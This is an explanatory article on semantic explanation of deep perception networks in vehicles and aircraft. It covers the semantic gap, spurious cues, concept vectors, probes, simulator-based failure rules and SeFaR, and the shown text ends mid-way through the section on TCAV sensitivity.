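# Semantic explanation of deep perception models in vehicles and aircraft

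## What a perception network does and why its reasoning is hard to see

A perception network is a deep neural network that turns sensor data into objects, classes or positions. In vehicles and aircraft, the data are mostly camera images. Cars use such networks to find pedestrians and lane markings, and experimental aircraft use them to follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Engineers train the network instead of programming the recognition themselves. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. Nobody can then tell from the weights what the network relies on. Semantic explanation aims to describe the network's behaviour or internal state in concepts that people use, such as "wheels", "shadow" or "runway edge". Developers want such descriptions to help them find faults,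 and safety assessors want them because they have to argue where errors come from and why the remaining ones are tolerable.

### From pixels to a braking or steering command

A camera image enters the network as a grid of numbers. The taxiing network in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) takes images of 240 by 320 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 230,400 numbers per image. None of these numbers means much alone, since the same grey value can belong to a coat or to wet asphalt.

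Analysts usually divide what follows into two parts. In the notation of Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, an encoder $f_{enc}$ turns the image $x$ into an internal representation, and a head $f_{head}$ turns this representation into the output:

$$f(x) = f_{head}(f_{enc}(x))$$

The representation in the middle, $f_{enc}(x)$, is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image inside the network. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) study an image classifier in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. Its encoder layers compute weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of the previous layer's values, and a final averaging step produces 512 numbers. Its head is a single linear layer that scores each of ten classes (truck, car, dog and so on) with a weighted sum of those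 numbers. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Where to divide the network into encoder and head is partly the analyst's choice, and Hu and colleagues also consider a second division.

A classifier of this kind gives one label for the whole image. A car could use one to identify a traffic sign, and the planning software would then act on the label. A wrong label is not always dangerous. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that if a network mistakes an unfamiliar stopping sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

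An object detector has to locate objects as well as name them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that uses a detector called YOLO. YOLO's "backbone" extracts features from the image, its "neck" combines them to handle objects of different sizes, and its "head" produces boxes with class probabilities. YOLO divides the image into a grid, predicts boxes with confidence scores for each cell, and discards redundant boxes that overlap. SMIRK brakes based on the remaining boxes, though so far only in a simulator, so it can fail to brake when a box is missing or brake unnecessarily when a box is false.

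A position regressor names no objects at all. TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, estimates two quantities from a camera on the aircraft's right wing: the cross-track error $p$, which is the sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error $\theta$, the angle between the aircraft's nose and that line. In the version that *SAVER* (2024) uses as a benchmark, these go straight into a steering formula:

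$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

With the aircraft 5 metres off the line and 10 degrees off in heading, the steering angle is −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees. The formula doesn't check the network's estimate, so if the network outputs 2 metres instead of 5, the steering angle is about −5.9 degrees and the aircraft turns back too weakly.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, measured how such errors affect the whole system. They ran over 4,000 simulated taxi runs and required the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When they replayed the failures they found using the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft always met the requirement, so the fault lay in perception rather than steering.

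### Opacity and the semantic gap

That result shows that the fault is in the network, but not what in the images caused it. Abrecht and colleagues list this "incomprehensibility" as a separate safety concern and give two reasons for it. First, training replaces feature extractors that engineers designed and understood with learned ones that mostly match no human category. Second, the network has so many neurons, with non-linear functions between them, that it is hard to see how the features combine into an output. The word "opacity" covers both problems. Engineers can inspect every weight, but that does not tell them why the network missed a particular pedestrian.

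A network's opacity matters more because of the semantic gap, the mismatch between the terms used in requirements and the data and operations inside the network. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) uses the example requirement "Always detect pedestrians". The requirement refers to a kind of thing in the street, but the network's input is raw pixels and its inner workings are arithmetic. Neither contains an item called "pedestrian" that an assessor could trace back to the requirement.

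Neither a formal definition nor a dictionary definition of "pedestrian" fully specifies what a perception system must detect. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries a definition in formal logic: an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, a torso, two arms and a head, suitably connected. Checking this formula against an image requires definitions of "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, and nobody has a complete one. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes wheelchair users, even though a braking system must stop for them too.

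Duan and Kuo (2021), in *Bridging Gap between Image Pixels and Semantics via Supervision*, describe the semantic gap between low-level image features and meaning as a problem known for decades, and argue that supervised learning, or training on human labels, is now the main way to bridge it. That seems right for the output, which carries the name "pedestrian", but the steps in between remain unnamed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses "semantic gap" for a related problem, the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and what its written requirements specify.

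The same gap affects the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions designers build a system for, such as weather, time of day and type of road or runway. Abrecht and colleagues, who take their definition from the SAE standard J3016, note that people write this domain in words while the network receives a distribution of pixels. For example, nobody could list every image that fits "light rain at dusk".

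### Why test accuracy does not close the gap

A network's inner workings matter even when it passes its tests, because it can pass by responding to the wrong feature. In an invented example, engineers test two networks that decide whether a pedestrian is ahead, using 1,000 images, half with a pedestrian and half without. Of the 500 pedestrians, 475 are on a zebra crossing, and 25 of the 500 empty scenes also show a crossing. Network A responds to the shape of a human body and makes some ordinary mistakes, while Network B responds only to the stripes of the crossing.

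| | Network A (body shape) | Network B (stripes) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, of 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Empty scenes judged correctly, of 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Test accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Pedestrians found in 200 new images without a crossing | 190 | 0 |

The first three rows give no reason to prefer either network. Even the numbers of misses and false alarms agree. The stripes are a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the data without making it right, and they fail as soon as somebody steps out between parked cars. (The 190 assumes that network A's mistakes have nothing to do with crossings.)

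Ordinary training produces such pairs, though rarely such pure ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave very differently in deployment. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, found a spurious cue in street scenes. They studied a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, and scored it by the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. For sidewalks it scored 0.59 over all test images, but 0.67 on images with cars and only 0.40 on images without. Scenes without cars may be harder for other reasons too, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the network relied on cars. But when they erased single cars from images and filled in the background,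 the sidewalk score changed noticeably in 22% of cases, which shows that the network was using the presence of a car to help tell road from sidewalk.

### Concepts and directions

Describing a network with words like "stripes" or "car" means using concepts. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) adopts the common definition of a concept as a notion that people can describe in natural language, including object parts ("beak"), materials, colours and properties of the whole scene ("sunny"). It also cites a narrower definition, under which a feature only counts as a concept if it matters to the model's decision. The wider definition is the better starting point, because an investigation has to find out whether a concept matters to the decision.

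Concepts are words and embeddings are lists of numbers, so an analyst needs some way to compare them. The usual one is to let a direction in the embedding space stand for a concept (a concept vector) and to measure how closely an image's embedding points the same way. The measure is cosine similarity. To compute it as Mangal and colleagues do, an analyst multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. For vectors $u$ and $v$ with $n$ entries each:

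$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_n v_n}{|u|\,|v|}, \qquad |u| = \sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_n^2}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of 512, and an image of a truck had the embedding (3, 4). Let "wheels" be the direction (4, 3) and "ears" the direction (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The truck's similarity to "wheels" is (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 24/25 = 0.96, so the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Its similarity to "ears" is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so those two are at right angles. Doubling the truck's embedding to (6, 8) changes neither result, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Vision-language models, which place images and texts in one space, use the same calculation to match pictures to captions.

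### Where in the image, and what is there

Saliency maps, also called attribution maps, are an older and still very common kind of explanation that does not use concepts. They colour the pixels that most influenced one particular output. Two cases from Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show their weakness. A network that estimates age from faces puts three people in three different age groups, yet all three maps highlight the area around the eyes. In a second network, the map for a bird called a Northern Flicker marks the head, which has a black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape was decisive. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the general point that knowing which part of an image the network used does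 not tell the user what it did with that part.

A semantic explanation names the visual features behind a prediction. In the age example, Achtibat and colleagues could point to large irides and round eyes for the small child, and to heavy wrinkles for the oldest person. For the bird, the dotted texture of the plumage mattered most. Hu and colleagues also object that attribution helps to debug single images but doesn't show faulty behaviour across many. Statements about concepts, however, can be counted over a whole test set.

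The names people give to a network's concepts can also mislead. Achtibat and colleagues chose labels such as "red spot" by looking at example images, and they say this choice rests on their subjective understanding. For Network B above, a saliency map for a pedestrian on a crossing would mark the road surface around the feet, and a reader would naturally mislabel it "legs". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. "Legs" would be plausible but unfaithful. In a safety argument, that is worse than having no explanation, because people would stop investigating when they should continue.

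### Three questions to ask of a concept

The standard test of whether a network represents a concept is a probe, a small model that engineers train to predict the concept from the embedding. If the probe succeeds on new images, the embedding contains information about the concept.

A successful probe shows that a network's internal units encode some information, but not that the output depends on it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, and three internal units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the second unit and multiplies the other two by zero. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but setting that unit to 500 leaves the output at 9. The inputs $i$ and $j$ affect the output only through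 the second unit, so the representation that the probe found has no effect on it.

Trained vision networks also contain information they don't use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. This kind of network divides the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. It also has a summary token, from which it reads the final answer. In the last layers, a probe recovered the total count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but replacing the tokens flipped the answer. A probe can therefore find information the network doesn't use and miss information it does. The experiment used one network and artificial images,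 with only 20 image pairs for the replacement test, so it doesn't show how common this mismatch is in pedestrian detectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing as one source of unused representations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which an intervention then has to confirm. Researchers can also intervene on the image. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), covering a runway marking with a patch made a TaxiNet run succeed where it had previously ended off the runway.

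Knowing that a network depends on a feature does not settle when the system will fail, which is the question a safety assessor cares about most. Shetty and colleagues found that erasing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot in 50% of cases, more than twice the rate for cars and sidewalks. They regard the plant dependence as harmless, since a pot without a plant does look like a bin, but the car dependence as potentially catastrophic for self-driving. The strength of a dependence is therefore a poor guide to its danger. People also find it hard to predict a network's behavior from an explanation. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a user study in which saliency maps helped participants learn which image features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very little help in anticipating its output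 on new images.

Fremont and colleagues noticed that TaxiNet did badly on clear afternoons and suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. The shadow therefore predicts one class of failures, and an operator could act on that. But the aircraft also veered off completely around 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, because another runway crosses there and interrupts the markings. A check for shadows would not have warned of this failure.

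## Choosing concepts and finding which ones go with failures

Most semantic explanations can only use concepts that someone listed beforehand. Fremont and colleagues, for example, could switch off the shadows in their simulator because they had already thought of shadows. An engineer therefore has to choose the concepts carefully before checking which ones go with failures.

### Deriving the list

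Most of the entries come from the requirement and the operational design domain. The engineer lists the visible parts of the object named in the requirement and the attributes that change how it looks, then adds scene conditions from the operational design domain, such as rain or dusk. The remaining entries are harder to think of, because they are things that can change in the picture without changing the correct output. The table gives partial lists for two invented requirements: "detect every pedestrian in the vehicle's path within 40 metres" and "on final approach, locate the edges of the runway".

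| | Pedestrian detection | Runway detection |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | head, torso, arms, legs; wheelchair, pram, walking frame | edge lines, centreline, threshold stripes, runway number, lights |
| Attributes | standing, walking or seated; distance; partly hidden | distance; viewing angle; asphalt or concrete; fresh or worn paint |
| Scene conditions | day, dusk, night; rain; low sun; wet road | day, dusk, night; haze; low sun; wet surface |
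| Should not matter | clothing colour, zebra crossing, parked cars, buildings behind | the aircraft's own shadow, tyre marks, colour of the grass, a nearby road, a crossing runway |

A concept that "should not matter" does not change the correct output, though it may make the image harder to interpret. A dark coat at dusk makes a person harder to see, but the car still has to brake. Rain does not change the correct output either, but it has its own row because scene conditions also mark the limits of the system. If the operational design domain excludes snow, the designers have not promised that the detector will work in snow, but something still has to detect the snow.

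Whether a concept belongs in the bottom row depends on the requirement. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. The type of vehicle ahead makes no difference to most driving rules, but it determines whether this one applies. The paper leaves this judgement to domain experts, because both the features and the requirements are in ordinary language.

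### Coarse, missing and correlated concepts

A concept is too coarse when it lumps together things that affect the network differently. In a list of runway concepts, "shadow" would cover the aircraft's own shadow, which disturbed TaxiNet, and the shadows of hangars and clouds, which may be harmless. Averaging over all of them could hide the effect of the aircraft's own shadow.

Engineers can test how finely to divide an object into parts. In *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, Galdi and Giot covered parts of pedestrians in drone images with a patch of the region's average colour and ran a detector on the result. Average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, was 86.5 out of 100 for uncovered pedestrians. It fell to 82.0 with the head covered, 79.8 with the legs (the bottom quarter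 of the body) covered, 68.4 with the whole lower half covered, and 35.3 with the upper half covered. The two halves have the same area, so patch size does not explain the difference between them, and the head alone does not explain the loss from covering the upper half. An engineer who tested only "head" and "legs" would have missed the most important region. Saliency maps would not have helped, because they concentrated on the legs.

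The experiment has two weaknesses. A flat patch on a person is itself unusual, so some of the drop may come from the patch. Galdi and Giot also define the parts as fixed fractions of the box around the person, with the head as the top eighth, which fits somebody standing upright better than somebody sitting or seen from steeply above.

If the list of concepts omits the cause of a failure, the analysis either leaves the failure unexplained or attributes it to something else in the image. A crossing runway caused TaxiNet's failures further along the runway, and nobody could have identified that cause from a list that included time of day, cloud and shadow but not a crossing runway.

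Correlated concepts are harder to notice because they produce a convincing explanation. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 30% of images with a wet road and 5% of images with a dry one, whatever the light. The test set has 200 images taken at dusk, 180 of them wet, and 200 taken by day, 20 of them wet. The expected failures are then:

- dusk: 0.30 · 180 + 0.05 · 20 = 55 of 200, or 27.5%
- day: 0.30 · 20 + 0.05 · 180 = 15 of 200, or 7.5%

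Dusk looks almost four times as dangerous as daylight, although the light has no effect. The remedy is to compare dry dusk with dry day, but the test set has only 20 images of dry dusk, with one expected failure among them. Engineers have to look for such thin combinations and fill them. (SemaLens, a toolset built on vision-language models, measures how well a set of images covers a list of concepts.)

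The wording of concepts also matters when a vision-language model is used to find them in images. In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP, a widely used model of this type, on small photographs of ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. CLIP assigns an image to the class whose text lies closest to it. The largest version they tried was right 95% of the time. When they added the broader categories above each class to the text, accuracy fell to 52% with categories from the dictionary database WordNet and 54% with those from the language model GPT-4. Classes under technical terms such as "non-mammalian vertebrate" fared worst. This was an initial study on one set of images not chosen for driving, but it gives reason to check whether a term from a safety standard, such as "vulnerable road user", works as well as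 "cyclist".

### Learning failure rules in a simulator

A simulator can produce chosen conditions on demand, such as dusk without rain, and it records every condition it used. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) used a simulator in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* to find conditions under which a car detector fails, mostly without looking inside the network.

The method starts with a description of a situation in SCENIC, a programming language whose programs define a range of scenes and how likely each one is. In one program, a car intrudes across a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway. The program fixes the position of the camera car, places the other car on the island 5 to 20 metres away at an angle of up to 90 degrees to either side, and picks a time between 6:00 and 18:00. It randomly chooses whatever its author leaves open,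 such as the weather and the other car's model and colour. The video game *Grand Theft Auto V* then renders each scene. Since the program sets all these values, every image comes with an exact list of its features, and nobody has to label it.

The next step was to mark each image as correct or incorrect. The detector was SqueezeDet, a small network from 2017, which they had trained on 10,000 other images from the game. A predicted box counted as a hit if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. From the hits ($TP$), false boxes ($FP$) and missed cars ($FN$), they computed the F1 score, which is equivalent to:

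$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

An image counted as correct if its score was above 0.8. This choice affects what the rules mean. With one car in the scene, a correct box plus a duplicate gives a score of 2/3, so the image counts as incorrect although the detector found the car. With four cars, three hits and a miss give 6/7, or 0.86, so the image counts as correct even if the missed car is the one about to cause a collision.

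For each of four situations, they then learned rules from 950 images and tested them on another 950. One method, the decision tree, splits the images again and again by whichever feature best separates correct from incorrect ones, and each path through the tree is a rule. The other, called anchors, starts from a single image and looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same. Anchors need many queries, and rendering a new scene for each would have taken too long. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict "correct" or "incorrect" from the features and ran the method on that. (A variant that added activation patterns of SqueezeDet's neurons gave the best rules for correct detections but mostly did worse on failures.)

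Finally, they wrote the failure rules back into the SCENIC programs and generated 500 new images from each. If a rule describes a real weakness, the new images should fail more often than the old ones, and they did:

| Situation | Images failing, original program | Images failing, with the best rule | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car intruding across a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | within 8.84 m, *x* coordinate at most −200.76, model "Pranger" |
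| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | a car closer than 11.3 m, after 7:30, any weather except "neutral" |
| Three cars merging, low sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | "neutral" weather, before 8:00, one car's heading, another's colour |
| One car cutting in, an oncoming one over the line | 10.4% | 57.3% | three particular models, three colour ranges |

The first rule is useful and surprising, because one would expect a detector to do better on a nearby car. *Linguistic Explanations of Black Box Deep Learning Detectors* describes a similar pattern for simulated drone images, with low confidence at short distances and high confidence at long ones. However, confidence is only the detector's own score, and it can be high even when the detection is wrong.

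The traffic-island scene also contains an example of a correlated concept. The best rule for correct detections was that the *x* coordinate is at least −198.1. A car's position on the game's map should not itself affect the detector, but the camera car stands at *x* = −209.1, so in this scene the rule amounts to the other car being more than 11 metres away. The rule would be meaningless if the camera car were moved. Kim and colleagues recognised this because they knew the scene. They had also added distance as a feature, since the game does not supply it.

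The rule for the cutting-in scene is much less useful. If the program draws each car's model at random from the 14 available, the three models in the rule occur together in about one scene in 2,700, and the rule's colour conditions make matching scenes rarer still. The detector often fails on scenes that match the rule, but these account for very few of its failures. In general, the failure rules covered very few of the failures in the test images, and in some cases none, so an engineer could not conclude that a scene outside the rules was safe.

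The game also placed pedestrians near the camera at random, although the programs did not specify any, and SqueezeDet often misidentified them as cars. The rules could not include these pedestrians because the game did not provide them as a feature. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why the anchors did no better than decision trees in the junction scene.

### Editing one feature at a time with SeFaR

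The features in that study were limited to those the game could control and those the researchers could calculate from them. SeFaR, Mozumder and colleagues' method, instead uses a generative model that edits existing images from written instructions. It can therefore vary anything the model can draw, including things no simulator has a setting for.

SeFaR starts from a requirement with a precondition $\phi_x$ on the image and a postcondition $\phi_y$ on the network's output. In one example, the precondition is that a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, and the postcondition is that the car does not accelerate. Write $N$ for the network and $\Delta(x,f)$ for the image $x$ after an edit to the feature $f$. For every image and every feature that should not matter, the network should satisfy:

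$$\big(\phi_x(x) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(x))\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\phi_x(\Delta(x,f)) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(\Delta(x,f)))\big)$$

If the network meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet it on the edited one. An edit that removes the vehicle in front tests nothing, because the precondition no longer holds.

The user arranges the features in trees, from general to specific. For example, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour. Type branches into truck, bus and sedan, and at most one of these can apply. Colour branches into black, green and blue, which can occur together. The user can also leave a branch open for features nobody has thought of, which partly solves the problem of missing concepts.

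In the example, the first round replaced the whole vehicle in front. The editing model produced several versions of each image, and SeFaR kept the ones on which the network broke the requirement. A vision-language model then compared each of these with its original and described the differences. Since it may write "blue" for one image and "dark blue" for another, SeFaR converts the descriptions to embeddings and groups the similar ones. The most common groups become possible causes to test in the next round. In the example, that round changed only the vehicle's colour or only its type, and a later round tested particular colours. SeFaR drops features that cause no failures and gives a lower priority to those that cause few. In this way, it found that teal led to failures, although teal was not in the user's tree.

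The later rounds matter because the algorithm measures how common a difference is among the failing images, and a colour could be common there just because the editing model uses it often. The group for blue covered 69% of the image pairs, but when SeFaR changed only the cars' colour to blue, 11.3% of the images failed, compared with 39.7% for green.

Mozumder and colleagues tested three networks: a driving model that outputs acceleration and steering and had learned from images in the CARLA simulator, a detector of people and traffic cones on an experimental NASA rover, and a network that marks large rocks in photographs from Mars. For each requirement they took 100 images on which the network behaved correctly and made ten edits per feature, or 1,000 tests. These are some of the results:

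| Requirement | Feature changed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle close in front: do not accelerate | colour to green | 39.7% |
| | colour to blue | 11.3% |
| | type to truck | 10.5% |
| | green truck | 25.5% |
| In the leftmost lane, no junction: do not steer left | background as a whole | 90.3% |
| | lighting | 29.1% |
| | traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | lighting and pole together | 51.3% |
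| Large rocks in view: detect them | weather to dust storm | 2.4% |

Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes make the network more vulnerable, but their figures only partly support this. If lighting and the pole acted independently, changing both would cause failures in 1 − 0.709 · 0.733 = 48% of tests. They measured 51.3%, so the combined result mostly reflects the two separate effects. A green truck caused fewer failures than the change to green alone. The 90.3% for the background as a whole also remains partly unexplained, since none of the specific causes in the table comes near it.

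Some apparent failures could come from edits that broke the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues used separate networks to test whether the edited images still met it, and on average 93.4% did. The worst case was changing the background when the light is green and the road ahead is clear, so the car should accelerate. Of those images, 84.3% passed the check, and the driving model failed on 63.7%. Even if every rejected image was among the failures, 48% of the tests would still be genuine failures. The true figure is probably higher, because the rejected images the researchers inspected by eye looked valid.

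Passed tests need scrutiny too. No change of background made the driving model accelerate towards a vehicle in front, but the model failed the green-light test. A model that simply stops accelerating on unfamiliar images would produce the same two results. On average, 16.3% of tests across the study failed. That figure appears to leave out pairs of requirement and feature for which the first round found no failures, so it probably overstates how often an arbitrary edit causes a failure.

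### Rules for finding people from drones

SCENIC and SeFaR both depend on artificial images. In *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI*, Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues (2025) instead learn their rules from drone recordings. The study, by Italy's National Research Council and the German Aerospace Center, uses 1,924 images of people on mostly grassy ground, taken from heights of 4 to 70 metres.

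Narteni and colleagues calculate a set of attributes from each image, note whether a deep-learning detector did well or badly on it, and train a classifier that expresses the link between attributes and performance as if-then rules. To illustrate this kind of weakness, they show an aerial photograph in which the detector finds a person on the left, and a darkened, noisy copy in which it misses that person.

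Attributes of this kind are less informative about the scene than "truck" or "dust storm", but software can calculate them for any new frame. The rules can therefore also serve as a runtime monitor, which runs beside the detector and raises an alert when a frame does not satisfy them. Narteni and colleagues connect this to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, some of whose new objectives call for monitoring the inputs to a machine-learning component.

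Using the rules to filter out images associated with bad performance improved both the detector's precision (the share of its detections that are real people) and its recall (the share of people it finds). Any filter that removes mostly hard images will have this effect, so the gain means little unless we also know what share of images the rules reject. Suppose a detector fails on 100 of 1,000 images, and the rules reject 300 images that include 70 of the failures. The failure rate on the rest falls from 10% to 4.3%, but the drone now has no usable answer for 300 images, 230 of which the detector would have handled correctly, and in a search for a missing person that loss could outweigh the lower failure rate.

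### What a failure rule leaves open

A rule that links a condition to failures does not show what the network represents. For example, SeFaR's result for green vehicles could arise because the driving model saw few green cars in training, because it responds to a large green patch as it does to a green traffic light, or because the green car blends into the trees behind it. These causes need different repairs. Adding green cars to the training data might fix the first problem but not the third. To tell the causes apart, an engineer has to look inside the network or design further edits, such as placing a green car in front of a grey wall.

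The rules are also limited by the source of the images. The Mars data contained no dust storms, so the 2.4% in the table depends on how an image-editing model draws one, with no real example for comparison. For the driving model and the rover, even the 100 starting images came from generative models. Some failures may be caused by traces of the generator that no camera would record, and real conditions that the generator draws badly go untested. Kim and colleagues trained and tested SqueezeDet on images from the same game, so only photographs of real cars at close range could show whether it misses those too.

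## Finding labelled concepts inside a network

To test whether Mozumder and colleagues' driving model confuses green vehicles with green traffic lights, an engineer has to find how the network represents "green light". Engineers usually collect images with and without the concept, pass both sets through the encoder, and look for a direction in the embedding space that separates them. This direction is used as the concept vector. According to Lee and colleagues, almost all later methods for labelled concepts in trained networks build on two from 2018, TCAV and Net2Vec. TCAV treats a concept as present or absent in an image, while Net2Vec also locates it within the image.

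### Learning a concept vector from examples

The engineer first picks a layer, since each layer represents the image differently. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) then fits a linear classifier to that layer's embeddings. For an embedding $h$ with $n$ numbers, the classifier computes

$$s(h) = w_1 h_1 + \dots + w_n h_n + b$$

and predicts that the concept is present if $s(h)$ is above zero. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. The embeddings with $s(h) = 0$ form a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept vector is $w$, which stands at right angles to this boundary, as Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, explain.

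A simpler variant needs no training. The engineer subtracts the average embedding of images without the concept from the average embedding of images with it. Suppose a layer has three channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned filter responds at each position, and here the engineer averages each grid into a single number. Two images with legs have the embeddings (4, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 3), which average to (3, 1, 2). Two images without legs have the embeddings (1, 2, 4) and (1, 0, 2), which average to (1, 1, 3). The concept vector for "leg" is the difference, (2, 0, −1). On average, channel 1 is higher when legs are present, channel 3 is lower, and channel 2 is the same.

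The two methods can give different vectors. Suppose one channel responds to both legs and bright light, a second responds only to bright light, and bright light is equally common in both sets of images. The difference of means is then proportional to (1, 0). A classifier can cancel the effect of the light by subtracting the second channel, which gives a vector close to (1, −1). This vector detects legs more accurately, but it doesn't point in the direction the embedding moves when legs appear.

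Both methods pick up anything that distinguishes the two sets of images. If most of the legs are on zebra crossings, the vector partly represents stripes. The images without legs should therefore come from similar streets and include empty crossings. Even with careful sampling, a different set of examples can noticeably shift the vector.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, tried a related method on a classifier for 43 types of German traffic sign, which was right 99.27% of the time. They described each type by its shape, colour, pictogram, number and whether it was crossed out, then fitted a linear map from the last hidden layer to these attributes. The classifier sometimes misclassified the end of an overtaking ban as the ban itself. In one case, the map gave "round, red, crossed out, cars, no number". No sign has this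 combination, so software could reject the prediction.

Brunner and colleagues found red fringes from the camera lens in the misread images and considered them the likely cause. This is plausible, but they assigned attributes by sign type instead of labelling each image. So "red" in their map may partly mean "similar to the signs that are red", in which case it just repeats the classifier's mistake.

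### Locating the concept with Net2Vec

Averaging each channel over the whole image removes the concept's position. Net2Vec keeps the grids, which are also called activation maps, and computes a weighted sum at every position. With $A_k(i,j)$ for the value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, the result is

$$m(i,j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k(i,j) + b\Big)$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The engineer trains the weights so that $m$, enlarged to the size of the image, matches a mask in which someone has marked the pixels that show the concept. The weights again form the concept vector. A value of $m$ above 0.5, which requires a weighted sum above zero, counts as a detection.

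Take the vector (2, 0, −1) from above, an offset of −1, and activation maps with only four positions:

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Weighted sum | Predicted | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | no leg | no leg |
| top right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | leg | no leg |
| bottom left | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | leg | leg |
| bottom right | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 | no leg | leg |

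The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the prediction and the label share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Here they share one position and together cover three, so the IoU is 1/3. For a test set, engineers add up the shared areas across all images and divide by the sum of the covered areas.

This score is harsh on small objects, as Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, points out. If a prediction extends one pixel too far on either side of a leg 20 pixels wide, the IoU is 20/22, or 0.91. The same error on a leg 4 pixels wide gives 4/6, or 0.67. A very low score can also be meaningless. The original Net2Vec averaged below 0.05 for parts of objects, and Schwalbe found that marking every pixel of every image achieves as much. (If legs cover 4% of the pixels, an all-leg mask has an IoU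 of 0.04.)

### Measuring whether the output depends on the concept

A high IoU or an accurate classifier shows that the network represents a concept. To find out whether the output depends on it, TCAV takes the gradient of the output along the concept vector $v$. With $h$ for the embedding of image $x$, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla f_{head}(h) \cdot v$$

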